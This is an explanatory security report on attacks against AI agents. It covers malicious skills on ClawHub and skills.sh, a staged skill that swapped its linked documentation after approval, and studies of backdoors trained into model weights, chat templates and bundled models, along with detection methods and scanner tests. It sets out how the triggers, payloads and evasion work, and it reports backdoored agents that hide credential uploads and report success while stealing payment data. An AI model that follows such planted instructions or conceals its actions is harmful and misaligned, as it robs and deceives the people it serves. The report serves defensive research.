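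Most of the skills contained no malware themselves, but their instructions led users to install it. A typical one had professional-looking documentation for a plausible tool, with a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program to install first. About a third posed as cryptocurrency tools, and others as YouTube downloaders, automatic updaters or connections to Gmail and Google Calendar. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't easily look inside, and Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal.

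Sources differ on who followed these instructions. Antiy CERT says they tricked the human reader into copying the command by hand. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the agent carried them out. Both are plausible, since the owner and the agent can read the same file and OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default. A cautious owner can refuse to paste a strange command into a terminal, but may never see one that the agent runs.

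On Macs, the malware was usually Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Koi reports that it takes saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, SSH keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro analysed a new variant that also took credentials from KeePass, a password manager. The Windows program could record keystrokes. The skill was bait, and the malware would have stolen much the same things from someone who had no agent.

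A few skills came closer to a backdoor in the agent itself. Two offered a working search of Polymarket, a prediction market, but contained one malicious line of code among hundreds of ordinary ones. The line ran whenever somebody searched, and it gave the attacker live control of the computer. Koi thinks the attacker put it there because reviewers tend to focus on installation. A weather skill called rankaj read one of the agent's settings files and sent its contents to an outside address. According to Antiy CERT, that file holds the owner's keys for paid AI services such as Claude, so a thief could use those services at the owner's expense.

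At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. After Koi's report, the registry's staff removed the known malicious skills by hand, and Steinberger added a way for users to report others. If three users reported a skill, the site hid it automatically. Antiy CERT called these measures necessary but far from sufficient. When it wrote its report, 60 malicious packages from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. A download doesn't show that the owner or the agent installed the "prerequisite", so the number of infected computers is unknown.

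ClawHub then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill. It approves those that look harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and repeats the scan every day. Steinberger described this as one layer of defence and said more would follow. The registry later added its own scanner and, in June, one from NVIDIA.

These checks made the registry safer, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked by May. Two used the same false prerequisites as in January, with a new server behind them. Another was one that JFrog had described publicly in March, and people could still download it two months later. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. (Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product, so Koi and Unit 42 are no longer independent of each other.)

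The remaining two made money through the agent's own behaviour instead of installing malware. One, letssendit, got many people's agents to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price. The other, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokerages to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any financial question, and to use the referral links in that list. The skill's file stated this in plain Chinese, but an owner who read only the agent's answers would have seen what looked like expert advice. Commission links are often legitimate, so the deception lay mostly in not telling the owner about them.

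### Add-ons that change after approval

The publisher of money-radar could change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list on the server. The skill's files would stay the same, so a reviewer who had approved them would have no reason to look again. Programmers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem, in which a system checks something and still relies on that check after the thing has changed.

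In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated such an attack on real users. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill that helped people build a landing page (a simple promotional website) with Stitch, Google's design tool. For setup, the skill sent the agent to a documentation page at an address that contained the word "stitch" but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe.

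AIR then submitted the skill to a public collection with about 36,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so a brand-new skill appeared under a well-known name. An Instagram advertisement brought in marketers, salespeople and designers. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the documentation page with one that contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but another script could have read files or reached a company's internal systems.

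In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the skill's file and the record of how it entered the collection. He points out that nearly every instruction would be good practice in an honest skill for a new product, including the advice to rely on the latest documentation and to spare the user the technical details. Only the address for the Stitch documentation was wrong, and to notice that, a careful human reader would have needed to know where Google really keeps it.

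AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It counted agents that ran the script, which is in principle better evidence than a download count. But nobody outside AIR has confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch a marketplace for vetted skills, which gave it a commercial reason to report a large one. The demonstration would be nearly as worrying with a tenth as many agents, because the method doesn't depend on scale.

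Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a similar attack that took place a few weeks later on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On July 2, 2026, an attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name very close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied all of Paperclip's code into it, including its skills. The copied skills, which were harmless, appeared on skills.sh by July 5. On July 11 the attacker added a malicious installation guide to the copied project in seven places, and the skills reached eighth place on the registry's list of trending skills the same day.

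The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. The agent opened the installation guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and the guide contained an instruction to run a program from the attacker's server. That program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, passwords for cloud services and databases, and the settings of AI coding tools and agents, and sent what it found to the attacker. The need to install or start Paperclip was the trigger, so someone who tried the skills on a computer where Paperclip was already running might have noticed nothing.

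By August 2, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs for this family of skills. Zenity Labs warns that these are not unique users. Several of the skills had counters near 300,000, and they came from the same place and referred to one another, so one person who installed the whole set could have added about six to the total. Oddly, one skill already had 2,264 installs on July 5, when the copy was three days old. The attacker may have inflated the counters to get onto the trending list, though Zenity Labs doesn't accuse anyone of this. An install also doesn't mean that the payload ran.

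The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. People have watched PyPI for malware for years and have good tools for it, whereas the malicious part of these skills was mostly a page of installation advice. The campaign was probably not isolated. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other dangerous skills, along with hundreds of empty package names that somebody seemed to be holding for later attacks.

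In all these cases, a reviewer could have judged the files correctly and still not known what the agent would run a week later. The owner's options depend on how the change arrives. The postmark-mcp backdoor came in a new version, so anyone who stayed on version 1.0.15 was safe. On skills.sh, the listing kept its name while the files behind it changed, and an owner with a saved copy of the approved files would have avoided the malicious guide. Neither precaution works against AIR's method, because the skill's files never changed. The owner would have had to stop the agent from following instructions on outside pages, or at least from installing anything without asking. Attackers on ClawHub had exploited the same gap months earlier by putting their Mac commands on public text-sharing sites. Unit 42 notes that this let them replace the malware without changing the published skill.

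### How the cases compare

| Case | Disguise | When it became harmful | Payload | Discovery | What removal left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Copy of a real company's tool server | About two days after the first release | Blind copies of outgoing mail | Koi's software flagged a change between versions; public after about 8 days | Installed copies, still sending mail |
| ClawHub campaign | Cryptocurrency, YouTube and office tools | On publication, in most cases | Theft of passwords and wallets; sometimes remote control | Koi examined the whole registry, 5 days after the first upload | Malware and scheduled jobs on users' computers |
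| skills.sh clones | Copy of Paperclip's own skills | 6 days after the first listing | Theft of keys and credentials | Zenity Labs ran the skills and watched them, 3 weeks after the change | Installed skills; copies in other repositories |
| AIR's demonstration | Helper for a Google design tool | When AIR replaced the linked page | The user's email address | AIR announced it | The skill itself, still in the public collection |

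Security researchers found the three real attacks by looking for malicious behavior, and none of the accounts credits a user who noticed an agent misbehaving. This is not surprising, because the mail arrived, the Polymarket search returned results, and the Paperclip skills did what their descriptions promised. Koi's comparison of versions worked for postmark-mcp, where one line had changed, but it would have found nothing in AIR's skill. Zenity Labs saw the theft because it ran the skills while the attacker's server was delivering the malware, and it would have seen nothing malicious if it had run them a month earlier.

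Removing a malicious tool or skill from a registry only stops new installations. Vercel and GitHub took down the copied Paperclip skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, but the attacker already had whatever credentials the program had collected. Those credentials keep working until their owners replace them, as does any password that someone emailed through postmark-mcp.

Deleting the skill may not be enough either, because the malware that the ClawHub skills installed is a separate program. Some of the fake updaters also scheduled a job that kept contacting the attacker after the skill was gone. Unit 42 found one of the campaign's original servers still active more than three months after Koi exposed it. An owner who installed one of these skills and followed its instructions should treat the whole computer as compromised and change their passwords from a different device.

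AIR's skill was still in the public collection in late September, three months after the company explained what it was. Hoppe found the file with its link to AIR's domain intact. The skill is harmless as long as AIR controls that domain. If the registration lapses, whoever buys the domain can write instructions for every agent that still has the skill.

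## How can a backdoor be trained into the model, and what gives it away?

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the model itself by slightly changing billions of its weights. Anyone who can fine-tune and publish a model can do this.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that its output becomes more like a set of example conversations. An attacker can plant a backdoor by preparing these examples in pairs. Both conversations in a pair have the same request and the same helpful reply, but one also includes a condition, such as a certain date, and an extra action that serves the attacker. No example states that the action depends on the condition, but the model learns to take the action only when the condition holds, because nothing else predicts it. If the condition were removed, the paired examples would contradict each other, and the model could do no better than to take the action about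 half the time.

The attacker therefore needs the clean examples as well as the poisoned ones. The clean examples keep the model useful, so that people adopt it, and stop the backdoor from activating on ordinary requests, where testers would notice it.

### From hidden text to hidden actions

Hubinger and colleagues made this kind of backdoor widely known with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour). In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to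 recognise its trigger more precisely, which makes the model look safer in tests even though the backdoor still works.

Those models only wrote text, so somebody had to use the bad code before it did any harm. Two papers from 2024 applied the idea to agents, which can do the harm themselves.

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in three open-weight agents that worked at a command line, browsed websites and shopped online. With at most 500 poisoned examples, the backdoors acted in more than 85% of triggered cases. The poisoned examples were few, but they made up half of the training data in the main experiments, as the review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Some triggers were in the user's request and made the agent, for example, download a malicious program, while others were in a web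 page and made it click a harmful link or buy a product the attacker chose.

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes backdoors that change an agent's final result from those that change only an intermediate step. An owner is less likely to notice a changed step, because the final result is still correct. The researchers tested both kinds on two collections of agent tasks and found both effective.

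If the trigger can be in a web page or an email, an attacker can set off the backdoor without access to the owner's computer. This resembles prompt injection, but the message doesn't have to contain an instruction. It could be an ordinary sentence that includes the trigger, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would find nothing.

The trigger can also be a subject that the victim is likely to bring up. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to react to ordinary words from live streaming, medicine and education. When these words came up, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to an outside server in a request that resembled a web search. The server's answer could then steer the conversation towards personal details that the attacker didn't have yet. An attacker can also use the subject to target particular people. For example,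 a dementia drug, one of the triggers in the study, would mostly select patients and their carers.

### The SilentCall experiment

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well a stolen-password backdoor could hide in a model that people might download for an agent such as OpenClaw. The study used two small open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

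The researchers, who work at the company Armada, used other AI models to write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant did software work by running commands. They made two copies of each. The clean copy gave a year before 2026 in the system message, the background information that an agent receives before the user's request. The poisoned copy gave the year as 2026 and included one extra tool call that uploaded the computer's stored credentials to an outside address. The address did not exist, and no real credentials were at risk. The researchers used a third of the conversations for training and kept the rest for testing. They also trained a comparison model of each size on the clean copies alone.

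In tests with 1,000 requests, the backdoored models made the extra call at least 99.6% of the time when the year was 2026 and at most 0.6% of the time when it was earlier. The comparison models never made it. The backdoored models nearly always made the extra call alongside the one the user had asked for, so the task still got done.

None of the replies in these tests mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original Qwen models the same call and its result, those models mentioned it in over 90% of their replies, so the backdoored models must have learned to leave it out. Nobody had rewarded them for this, but the replies in the poisoned examples were copied from the clean ones, which had no upload to mention. An attacker who only wants to train a model to steal data can therefore also train it to conceal the theft without trying to.

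Benchmarks, the standard tests people use to choose models, did not reveal the backdoor either. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger backdoored models scored within a point of the original Qwen model. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, but the comparison model dropped by seven, so fine-tuning in general caused the decline. A few individual benchmarks showed larger gaps between backdoored and comparison models, but these would give someone choosing a model no reason to suspect a backdoor, since fine-tuning often raises some scores and lowers others.

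A date trigger makes a backdoor hard to catch by testing the model before use. A company that had tested such a model thoroughly in December 2025 would have seen it work perfectly, and the theft would have begun on New Year's Day. A tester could have caught this backdoor by changing the date, but the researchers note that a region, an account or a topic could also serve as the trigger, and nobody can try every possibility. Some scanners instead try to recover an unknown trigger from the model's weights.

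### How many poisoned examples it takes

Pallakonda and colleagues also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it acted in at least 90% of triggered cases. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but it still depended partly on the random starting point. Four runs that used the same 2,000 poisoned examples and differed only in that starting point had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss, which engineers watch to monitor training, was almost identical in all four, so a company that had unknowingly trained on poisoned data could not have used it to tell whether the backdoor had taken hold.

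Training on more poisoned examples than clean ones made the backdoor easier to notice. In those runs, only 7 of 27 installed backdoors stayed almost entirely inactive on ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 in the other runs.

*BadAgent* needed no more than 500 examples for different models and tasks, so 750 is not a general minimum. Each of the 161 runs also went through its data twice, so runs with fewer examples were shorter, and some may have failed partly for that reason.

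Far fewer poisoned examples were enough in an earlier study of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of web text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Poisoning the data with 250 documents made models of every size produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in their input, but 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, which contained more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models' data.

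The two numbers are hard to compare directly because producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than making one exact tool call and then carrying on as usual, and because the two studies measured success differently. The attackers also differ, since someone who puts 250 documents on the web needs no access to the company that trains the model, whereas the attacker in *SilentCall* is the publisher. Neither study showed that a few hundred web pages could plant a working tool-call backdoor, or that such a backdoor would survive all the training that follows pretraining.

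Both studies found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Adding clean data is therefore a poor defence, and it makes the poison harder to find by hand. *SilentCall* used only far smaller sets, but if 1,000 poisoned examples also worked in a set of a million, a reviewer who read 500 examples at random would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example.

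### Four ways of looking for the hidden call

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways to detect their own backdoor. The first three worked to some degree, but they require very different kinds of access.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that checks each tool call before it runs | Only the calls | Caught all 3,181 malicious calls; flagged 1.73% of 6,826 harmless ones |
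| Sampling at high temperature | The weights, and a way to recognise the hidden call | At temperature 2.0, backdoored models made the call in 2% to 4% of ordinary requests; clean models never did |
| Comparison of weight drift | The base model, and a clean model trained by the same recipe | The largest shift in the weights was 2.2 times the clean model's in the smaller model and 1.5 times in the larger |
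| Alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks, and the same kind of clean model | No reliable difference |

**The monitor** works in two steps. A small classifier reads each tool call and rates it safe, worrying or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but it flagged 16% of the harmless ones. Many of those were commands that looked dangerous out of context, such as changing permissions on a shared disk. The second step cleared most of them and took about half a second per call on average.

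An agent that makes 500 harmless calls a day would still cause about nine false alarms a day (500 × 0.0173 = 8.65). A security team could manage that, but a small-business owner would find it tiresome and might soon start approving everything. With GPT-5 nano, a commercial model, as the judge, the rate fell to 0.67%, or three or four alarms a day, but the average delay rose to two seconds and the conversations went to an outside company. The smallest model tested was worse than no judge in two cases, where it overruled the classifier and let the theft through. In both, the user was asking about cloud storage credentials, so an upload to cloud storage looked relevant.

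The perfect detection rate comes from a narrow test, in which all 3,181 malicious calls were the same command in different conversations. The command was also fairly blatant, since it sent all of the computer's environment settings to an address whose name included "exfil", short for exfiltration. The researchers kept that name out of the classifier's training data, but it may still have helped the classifier detect the command. A backdoor like the one Zhang and Pei built, which hides stolen data in what looks like a web search, would be a harder test. A mail assistant that sends one extra email would also be harder, because the harmless calls in the test were all commands for software work.

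**High-temperature sampling** is a way to look for the backdoor before anyone uses the model. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Without the trigger, the backdoored models almost never made the hidden call at low temperatures, but at temperature 2.0, well above normal use, they made it in 2% to 4% of answers to ordinary requests. The comparison models, whose training data didn't include the call, never made it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures.

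A tester can make up for a low rate by taking more samples. If the call appears in 2% of answers and the answers are independent, 200 samples would expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. At a rate of 0.3%, which the smaller model showed at temperature zero, the same number of samples would expose it only 45% of the time. The tester should use mock tools and fake credentials so that a hidden call can't do any damage.

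In the experiment, the researchers recognised the hidden call by searching for its text, which a real tester wouldn't know. The monitor's classifier might recognise such a call without that text, but they did not try combining the classifier with this method on other payloads. The combination could well raise many false alarms, because very high temperatures make any model less coherent, and a harmless model may then produce odd commands too. Someone who rents a hosted model and cannot set the temperature that high also cannot use the method.

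**The weight comparison** works because all fine-tuning moves a model's weights away from the base model's. The researchers measured the change in each block of weights with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The highest value in any block was 0.0067 for the smaller backdoored model and 0.0030 for the clean model.

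Part of that difference came from longer training, because the backdoored models had twice as much data. When the researchers compared models after the same number of training steps, the ratio for the larger model fell from 1.46 to 1.25. That is below their suggested warning level of 1.3, so they had to rely on a second measure, of the model's internal activity. They trained only one clean model of each size, so it is hard to know how much two harmless models would differ. A defender also needs to know how the publisher trained the suspect model, and a dishonest publisher can lie about it. These weaknesses make the comparison the least convincing of the three methods that worked. A model registry is more likely than an owner to have the means for it.

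**Alignment benchmarks** test whether a model is truthful, unbiased and sensible about refusing requests. Four such benchmarks did not reliably separate the backdoored models from the clean ones, although the researchers had thought that poisoning might damage these qualities. On one benchmark, the backdoored models did better. This is probably because a benchmark averages over ordinary questions, and the backdoor changes nothing until the trigger appears.

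All these results come from one payload, one trigger and one family of small models. Larger models could leak either less or more at high temperatures. The monitor would miss a payload that needs no suspicious tool call, such as a secret loyalty that tilts the agent's advice towards one company. But it has an advantage over the other methods in detecting theft, because it can catch the tool call whatever the trigger is.

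### Backdoors in the files around the model

Most people who run a model at home download a smaller, compressed version made by a volunteer instead of the original release. That volunteer has as much power to add a backdoor as the original publisher does. The volunteer may not even need to change the weights, because GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, packs them into a single file with the tokenizer and the chat template.

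A chat template is a small program that runs every time the model is used and marks who is speaking in the conversation. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to such templates that checked the conversation for a particular phrase. If the phrase was there, the template added an instruction to the system message, where models tend to obey it. Otherwise, its output was unchanged. They tested this on 18 models from seven families. When the phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible.

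The researchers also tested two real agent programs. In one, an agent had to buy two items from a mock online shop. When the payment form appeared, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server. It then filled in the form, completed the purchase and reported success. This happened in all four trials that reached the payment form and in none of the three that didn't. In the other program, a coding agent built a web application and worked normally until the developer asked it to make the application ready for production. It did so, but also added a link to a malicious script and did not mention this in its explanation.

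The attack was less reliable in a larger test with AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks. The hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of triggered cases with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third, Qwen3-8B. The rate was lower for Qwen3-8B mostly because it focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it deliberately resisted. A defence that marks outside material as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instruction came from the template and not from anything the agent had read.

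Checks on the weights would not find this backdoor, since the weights are unchanged. The researchers uploaded several of their models to Hugging Face, the largest public site for open-weight models, where they passed all the automatic security scans. The researchers later took the models down. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

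A template is readable text, so Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it line by line with the one the model's maker published, and they released a tool for this. They warn that companies often customise their templates for good reasons, so the comparison would raise many false alarms on a public site. An individual owner can largely avoid this problem by using the official template. Public sites may still be able to screen templates, because in April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 different templates, few enough for people to review by hand.

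A skill can also come with its own model. In *BADSKILL*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) built skills for everyday jobs, such as tidying notes and converting units, that each included a small language model. This model processed the settings of every request and selected either the skill's normal job or a hidden one. It was trained to select the hidden one only when two or three ordinary-looking settings occurred together. Across eight models, the attack's average success rate was between 97.5% and 99.5%. With only 3% of the training examples poisoned, it was still 91.7%.

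A reviewer who reads such a skill's code can't see the trigger, which is in the small model's weights. But the hidden action has to be somewhere in the skill, and the reviewer can ask why it is there. The size of the download is another warning sign. The smallest model in the study had 494 million parameters, which normally take up about a gigabyte, far more than a skill for converting units should need. The experiment was quite artificial, because it used a simplified imitation of OpenClaw, the payload only wrote a harmless marker file, and the researchers tested no defences.

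### Planning, memory and tools compared

A trigger can reach an agent at different points in its work. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven known attacks on an agent's planning, memory and tools. In most of them, the model itself was clean and the poison was in something it read, such as a stored document.

Attacks through memory were the most successful for four of the five model families. With OpenAI's GPT models, they succeeded in 78% of cases, compared with 60% for attacks through tools and 44% for attacks on planning. With DeepSeek's models, attacks through tools were slightly more successful. Memory attacks probably work well because the agent keeps retrieving the same poisoned text, so a single planted entry can influence many steps.

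The averages are not a good basis for deciding which part of an agent to protect first, because each covers only two or three attacks, or one for some models. They also leave out a web-browsing task, which was reported separately. Claude's average for planning attacks was only 10%, but the same attack succeeded in 97% of cases on the web task. The models in the comparison, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, are also no longer the newest.

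*BadAgent*, the only attack in the comparison that requires changing the model's weights, succeeded in 7% to 27% of cases, far below the 85% reported in the original paper. The models and tasks were different, so neither figure shows what an attacker could usually expect, but the gap suggests that success rates from one set-up may not apply to another. The researchers also tried a detection method designed for chatbots, which looks for words that a model produces with unusual confidence. It worked poorly on agents because the words that carried out the attack were only slightly, and inconsistently, more probable than the others.

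As in *SilentCall*, an agent could do its job well while serving the attacker. In one coding test, a poisoned memory made a Qwen model carry out the attacker's command in 88% of cases, but its score on the assigned task fell only from 78% to 76%.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

An owner who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it by training the model on clean examples, but this often fails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the backdoors in the *BadAgent* experiments generally still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text did weaken a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, but slowly, and at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain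 the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues studied whether a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. They used one model, Qwen3-8B. The original backdoors linked triggers such as a city or a language to actions such as transferring money or deleting files.

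In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the first backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead. When the two triggers were of the same general kind, for example both cities, the original backdoor never survived intact. However, the defender doesn't know what kind of trigger to imitate.

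The next step, training the model to ignore the known trigger, removed most of what was left. In 22 of the 40 reported runs, the researchers trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and the original backdoor then succeeded less than 5% of the time in all but one. In the other 18, they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, which worked in 14. Training the model to carry on with the task therefore seems to work better, though the difference rests on a few runs.

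An attacker can make backdoors harder to erase by planting several at once. In models with two to four backdoors, adding a new one erased the old ones only 36% of the time. But retraining the models to remove one backdoor with a known trigger also disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors in them.

A repaired model may still recognise the old trigger. Researchers found traces of the trigger in one such model's internal activity, although its final answer was harmless. It is unclear whether later training could bring the old behaviour back.

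The researchers could tell which repairs had worked because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers. An owner who used the same method on a downloaded model would see it behave normally before and after, whether or not it had contained a backdoor. The repair can also make the model slightly worse at its job, and it would not remove a malicious chat template, which is not part of the weights.

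## Do checks on tools and skills catch malicious ones before they are installed?

A skill is mostly readable text, so it is much easier to inspect than a model's weights. Registries and security companies search the files for suspicious patterns, ask a language model to read them, have a person read them, or run the skill in a sandbox and record what it does. Each of these checks catches some malicious skills, but nobody has published a test in which any of them caught every one.

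### Checks that read the files

A pattern scanner checks a tool or skill against a list of rules. One rule might match a command that downloads and runs a program, and another might match the folder where a computer keeps its SSH keys. The scan takes seconds and gives the same result every time. But a rule can't detect why a skill does something. For example, a backup skill and a skill that steals files both have to read many files and send them elsewhere.

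A scanner can use a language model to check whether a skill's instructions and scripts fit its advertised purpose. The model may flag a unit converter that requests the owner's mail password, even if no rule covers that case.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sites and generated most of the others with an AI model, keeping only those that did something harmful when an agent ran them. The table shows seven of the set-ups.

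| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Pattern rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Pattern rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Pattern rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
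| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |

The Cisco and Sentry scanners are the most informative because the researchers tested each with and without a language model. Without the model, the scanners' rules missed many malicious skills because the harmful step is often an ordinary-looking sentence with nothing for a rule to match. Adding the model greatly improved detection, but it also made the scanners flag many more harmless skills. Many harmless skills install helper programs or ask for passwords, which the model often mistakes for signs of malice.

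VirusTotal raised only four false alarms, but the test favored it because the harmless skills were popular ones that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

A scanner's detection rate also depends heavily on which malicious skills it is tested on. In the real sample, 86% of the skills used the false "prerequisites" of the ClawHub campaign, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal ranked near the bottom on the whole collection but at the top on the real skills alone, and its detection rates on the two differed by 66 percentage points. A company that tests its scanner only on skills from that campaign can therefore report excellent results even if the scanner would miss most other attacks.

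### What human reviewers add

A person who knows the subject can notice things that a scanner misses, such as a documentation link that leads to the wrong company, but too few people review skills. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, examined 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June and found that 78% had no stars and no comments. Even a star is weak evidence of review, since people can give one without opening the files. Among the skills whose text they could analyse, 85% mentioned a sensitive capability such as running commands or using passwords.

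The top 10% of skills received 47% of downloads. A registry that could pay for only 6,500 careful reviews could therefore cover nearly half of all downloads by reviewing the most popular skills first. This would do little to catch new malicious skills, because they have few downloads at first.

Xiong and Zhang also tested ClawHub's scanners against human judgment. Two people with experience in software security each read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They judged that 69 deserved a closer look. The researchers weighted the results to represent the 276 skills from which they drew the sample, and estimated that the three scanners each caught between 22% and 61% of such cases. These figures make the scanners look worse than they are, because the readers also flagged privacy and financial concerns in skills that were not malicious, which a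 malware scanner isn't designed to find. The 276 skills were the ones whose exact files the researchers could recover, so they may not be typical of the registry.

### Automatic scanning on ClawHub

When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub packs its files into an archive and computes a hash, a short code that identifies the exact contents. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that hash, it returns the earlier verdict. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the archive to VirusTotal, and a tool based on Google's Gemini model summarises what the instructions and scripts do.

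In its announcement of the arrangement, OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet". Steinberger signed it with Jamieson O'Reilly, who had become OpenClaw's lead security adviser, and VirusTotal's Bernardo Quintero. They told users that a malicious instruction in everyday language won't match a virus signature, that a carefully written prompt injection won't be in a database of known threats, and that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe. In May, ClawHub's audit page still showed "Pass" for one of the malicious skills that Unit 42 found.

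In June, OpenClaw described a larger system called ClawScan. In it, an AI agent receives three scanners' results and information about the publisher, then judges the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. The scanners are VirusTotal, ClawHub's own pattern rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses rules and a language model to look for hidden instructions and excessive powers.

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills, although the developers had expected them to mostly agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 468 of 67,453 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the registry, compared with about 8% for VirusTotal and 7% for the pattern rules.

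The researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, are probably right that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 14, which makes sense if most of them contained known malware. But ClawScan received the scanners' results before making its judgments, so its agreement with VirusTotal isn't independent evidence that VirusTotal was right. The disagreement also doesn't show how many malicious skills all three missed.

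OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, as it stood in late November 2026, lists SkillSpector, Tencent's scanner and ClawScan's own analysis as the parts of each public audit. The page shows a verdict and a risk level, which describes how much power a skill has when it works as intended. An honest skill that publishes to the owner's website may therefore get a medium rating. Both are worth reading, because a skill with a "Pass" could do more harm if it can read all the owner's mail than if it only converts units.

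### Watching what a skill does

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight scanners detect malicious skills that have been disguised to avoid them. The researchers, most of them at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, collected 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub and disguised them in two ways without changing what the skills did. With the more effective disguise, each scanner missed at least 90% of the skills it had previously flagged.

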